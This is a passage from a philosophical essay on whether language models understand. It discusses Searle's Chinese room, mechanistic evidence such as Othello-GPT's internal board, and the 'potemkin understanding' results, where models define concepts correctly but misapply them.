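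Hills and Duncan Pritchard take a position in between. Suppose your house burns down because of faulty wiring, and you happen to ask the only person in town who will tell you the truth. They think you can understand why it burned down, even though you were too lucky to count as knowing. A model that learns a good proof from a web full of good and bad ones is in a somewhat similar position.

Hills' account is the most demanding for a borrowed method in another way, because someone who has read the method in ten thousand textbooks understands it only if they can also explain and adapt it. Altered-problem tests check for part of that ability.

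### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gives an argument that would make all of these tests irrelevant. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and identifies the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which ones to hand back in response to those he receives. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story," another "questions," and the symbols he hands back "answers." His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story.

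A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either. Block objected to a machine that looks up its replies, but Searle's argument applies to any program, so a model that had invented the slope formula would understand slopes no better than one that had copied it. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but he denies that running a program is ever enough for thinking.

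The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others suggest putting the room inside a robot with a camera and motors, so that the symbols are connected to the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle thinks this changes nothing, because the man inside would still only be following rules for symbols.

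Searle's answer to the systems reply has a gap. The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't rule out that a process he carries out understands it, just as his ignorance of chemistry doesn't rule out that his body digests starch. Searle considers a version of this objection and replies that the Chinese part of the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That may be true with a very simple rule book. But to answer any question about a story in which a customer storms out over a burnt hamburger, the rules would probably have to keep track of who ordered what and whether anyone ate it. Searle would say that this is also just symbol manipulation. Perhaps it is, but it's no longer obvious that symbol manipulation of this kind has nothing to do with understanding.

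### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and ask whether anything inside a model performs that function. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a feature connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that an Anthropic team found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in many languages, and was most active only for this bridge. When the team set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

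Many philosophers think it must be possible to misapply a real concept. Beckmann and Queloz present an argument that features meet this condition. Training kept the bridge feature because it helped the model predict text about the bridge, so helping with those predictions is its function, much as pumping blood is the function of a heart. Activating the feature for something else is then a mistake. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a particular theory of what functions are.

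The next level is understanding the state of the world, which requires connections between features. In a simplified picture, a single large weight from a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. In a real model, both the features and the link are spread over many neurons. Storing such links is weak evidence of understanding by itself, because a phone book also links names to facts. The evidence is stronger if a model can update its facts when the world changes, and Beckmann and Queloz use a board game as their example.

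### How Othello-GPT keeps track of a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs change color. Suppose C4 is black, D4 and E4 are white, and F4 is empty. If black plays F4, D4 and E4 turn black. The color of a disc therefore depends on later moves as well as on who placed it.

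Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". It never saw a board or the rules. They left every game that begins with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data. The model still predicted legal moves in those games, so it can't just have memorized sequences.

The model could still have relied on many loose associations between moves. The researchers therefore trained a probe for each square to predict from the model's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. Simple probes, which look for a single direction per answer, did badly. More complex ones got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. This didn't settle whether the model represented the board, because a complex probe may itself work out the board from information about the moves.

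Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of that doubt by looking for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Simple probes then read nearly every square correctly. Earlier simple probes had failed because the direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next.

To check whether the model uses this information, both teams edited the internal board. When they changed the recorded color of a disc or erased one, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Like the Texas and California swap in Haiku, this is strong evidence that the model uses the information. It also partly answers Searle's worry that information in a computer exists only in people's interpretation of it, because editing this part of the model changes its moves as a change to the real board would, however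 anyone interprets it.

The training data also affected how the model used the board. When a version was trained on random games, its predictions depended mainly on the squares that made a move legal. When another was trained on championship games, its predictions also depended on distant squares, as an expert's choice of move would. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a grasp of the position as a whole, which fits Grimm's picture of a map showing how things depend on one another.

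They found that the directions for neighboring squares also lie close together, so plotting them roughly reproduces the grid. This is weaker evidence because they didn't test whether the model uses the arrangement, and because Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of it even with probes trained on scrambled lists of moves.

Othello is also a small game with no hidden information. The model seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when few squares are empty and simpler rules of thumb work well enough. A model that can track 64 squares may not be able to track a war or an economy, and even if it could, training may lead it to use a shortcut instead.

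### Does the adding network understand addition?

Principled understanding, the highest level, requires a model to replace its memorized cases with a compact circuit that produces them all. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the tiny network that adds modulo 113, which stopped relying on stored sums once it had learned to add angles. They argue that its circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because it unifies many facts under one principle, relies on true geometry and handles new sums correctly.

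But this network is much like the clerk. It follows a correct rule, and nothing in it represents why the rule is correct. Its two inputs can change, but its modulus is fixed, so it can't compute sums modulo 112. Someone who understood the method would only have to divide the circle into 112 steps. If compressing many cases into one principle is enough for understanding, there is a good case that the network understands, but by Hills' standard it has almost no understanding.

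The network's method is also frozen after training. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallized understanding and contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle when a new kind of problem comes up. One test of fluid understanding is the ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Beckmann and Queloz consider language models much weaker at this than people, and quote critics who say that models only combine "program templates" from training. The new combinations that models found in mathematics in 2026 make this contrast look less sharp. Even so, Beckmann and Queloz's reply to the critics is useful for Tao's question. They argue that a template learned in training can itself capture how things are connected, so calling a method a trick doesn't show that the model has no understanding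 of it.

### Good and bad mechanisms side by side

The most serious objection to this account, which comes from the same kind of research that supports it, is that models rarely use one mechanism at a time. Haiku reached Austin through Texas and also through a direct association with Dallas. Othello-GPT has an internal board, but it also has neurons that respond to narrow local patterns, and others that track how far the game has gone and favor moves common at that stage. If the answer comes from all of a model's mechanisms together, it's unclear why we should credit it to the best one.

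Worse mechanisms can also override better ones. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies in which researchers found a circuit that correctly handles an argument's logical form, regardless of its subject. Other mechanisms in the same model respond to whether the statements sound plausible, and they can outweigh the circuit. The model was less likely to accept the argument "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, therefore some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and edible fruits.

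Beckmann and Queloz accept most of this and call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They argue that we should ask which mechanisms handle a particular task in a particular model, and whether those mechanisms make the right connections, rather than whether models in general understand. A model that recites a memorized answer doesn't understand it, but this doesn't negate the understanding it shows elsewhere.

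They also point out that people rely on shortcuts but can notice and override them, and that people try to explain as much as possible with as few principles as possible. In their view, models don't strive for this, so we can't tell from a long record of right answers whether a model relies on a few good principles or many shallow rules. They conclude that models can understand some things and still not deserve the trust we give to people who understand them.

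The point about trust is convincing. The contrast with people probably gives them too much credit, because the search for a few unifying principles describes good science better than everyday thought. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, irrelevant content influenced many people's answers about simple events. Some models now also stop partway through a solution to re-evaluate their approach, which is at least a step towards overriding a shortcut.

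The answer leaves open the hardest case, in which a principle and a shortcut both contribute to the same output. Researchers could make progress by suppressing each in turn. If a model still gets the answer without the shortcut but fails without the principle, it's fair to say that it relied on the principle for that problem. If either is enough on its own, there may be nothing more to find out about which one produced the answer.

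### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence that models only appear to understand. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

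Mancoridis and colleagues argue that we trust short exams for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get it wrong every time, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, they might pass the keystone and still lack the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

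To measure it, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used each concept's definition as its keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, write an example, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit. In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample and later had to say which it was.

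The table gives the percentage of mistakes. For the first three tasks, it includes only cases where the model had defined the concept correctly. The paper doubles its rates for judging and for self-contradiction so that guessing scores 100%. The figures here are not doubled, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples | Contradicting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
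| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

Overall, the models made mistakes in 27.5% of judgments, 40% of writing tasks and 40% of editing tasks. Each model wrote only 32 examples, so most of the differences between models in the writing column could be due to chance.

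Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from the last column that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. That may be true of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted themselves but made many mistakes, so it seems more likely that they were consistently wrong about a concept, or understood it but lacked the skill to use it.

They also ran a test that needs no human graders. After a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. For example, a Claude model correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but did not agree with this answer when grading it. Across all models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, again without doubling.

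The paper calls this a lower bound on how often models misunderstand, because the test misses errors that a model repeats when grading. But the test also had models write slightly wrong answers on purpose, to check that they didn't simply approve everything. If a model wrote a correct answer instead and then rightly approved it, the test would count a misunderstanding when the model had only failed to follow instructions. The true rate could therefore be below the stated lower bound.

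### How strong is the evidence?

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Students often memorize a definition for an exam and can't apply it, so a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding in people too. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples and didn't measure how often people make them. The missing comparison is a serious problem, because their argument is that models fail in ways people don't.

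*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* also objects that doubling the rates makes them look worse. This is fair for the judging task, where a reader could easily take 55% to be the share of wrong answers. But the reply also halves the rates for writing and editing, which the original paper had never doubled, so it gives those error rates as 20% instead of 40%.

Some of the tasks may also measure something other than understanding. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioral scientists labelled the posts, but experts could reasonably disagree about whether an angry post shows a particular bias. Rhyme depends on sound, and a language model that has only processed text has no direct access to sound. A deaf poet might define a slant rhyme perfectly and still misjudge some pairs of words.

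Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that giving a correct definition isn't enough to show understanding. They simulated stricter keystones, which also required several correct judgments, and found that passing them made later success only modestly more likely. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

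Even with these problems, a 40% error rate after a correct definition is high, and it's hard to believe that people who understood the concepts would do as badly. The results are good evidence that these models' ability to recite a definition was a poor guide to what else they could do. They are weaker evidence that the models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't infer much from the exact rates about the best models of late 2026.

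Newer models still sometimes fail to use relevant knowledge. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, they had the relevant medical knowledge but didn't use it to reach a definite decision. These rates aren't comparable with those for the potemkin tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate partly because it chose a treatment more readily, often the wrong one. Recommending another opinion may also show good judgment when a wrong decision could harm a patient.

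*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes models that correctly identified a problem and then chose the wrong remedy. Doctors can also diagnose diseases they can't treat, but a good doctor knows this and refers the patient. The paper argues that models lack this awareness of their limits. That seems too sweeping, since Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found features for a model's confidence in its own answers. But a model may have such a feature and not use it when it matters.

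### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts researchers could check. They could give the potemkin tasks to people who have just defined the concepts correctly. If people also got 40% of the examples wrong, it would be hard to defend the claim that models misunderstand concepts in a way humans don't. Repeating the tasks with each new generation of models would show whether the gap is closing.

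Looking inside the models would help too, because Mancoridis and colleagues studied only the models' answers. Suppose a model has a feature for slant rhymes. If it's active when the model defines the term but not when it judges examples, the model has probably just memorized the definition. If it's active in both cases and suppressing it damages both, the model has something like a single concept that it applies badly. The motley mix that Beckmann and Queloz describe makes either result possible.

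Other questions need philosophical argument as well as experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the part of a model that carries information from what the information is about. Experiments can identify the direction in Othello-GPT that changes when a disc changes color. Whether this direction represents a disc on a board, or only patterns in lists of moves, depends partly on what determines what a representation is about. That could be what activates the representation, how it affects the output, or what training selected it for. Researchers have to choose a theory of representation before they can say which experiment would count as evidence.

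The disagreement with Searle is even less open to testing. He grants that a program's answers may be perfect and its internal workings as sophisticated as we like, so no new result about a model's answers or circuits could change his conclusion. He also denies that the dispute is just about a word. He agrees that understanding comes in degrees (his French is better than his German), but insists that he understands English and that his adding machine understands nothing. He is right that there are clear cases at both ends, but language models are far from both. An adding machine, for instance, can't explain a proof or find the mistake in one.

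Whether the adding network understands addition depends mostly on how we use the word "understand". Everyone can agree that it computes every sum correctly by a compact method, but can't change the modulus or explain its method. People who disagree about whether to call this understanding would still predict the same behavior in every test. The same is true of the clerk, though we hardly feel the need to decide whether she understands. It's more useful to say that she can apply the rule to any invoice but won't know what to do if the divisor changes to 7.

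Kvanvig and Grimm could likewise agree on everything that happened to the reader of the faulty history book and still disagree about whether she understands the Comanche. But their dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. If a model learned a sound method from sound textbooks, both would accept its source as reliable enough and would want to know whether the model grasps how the parts of the method fit together.
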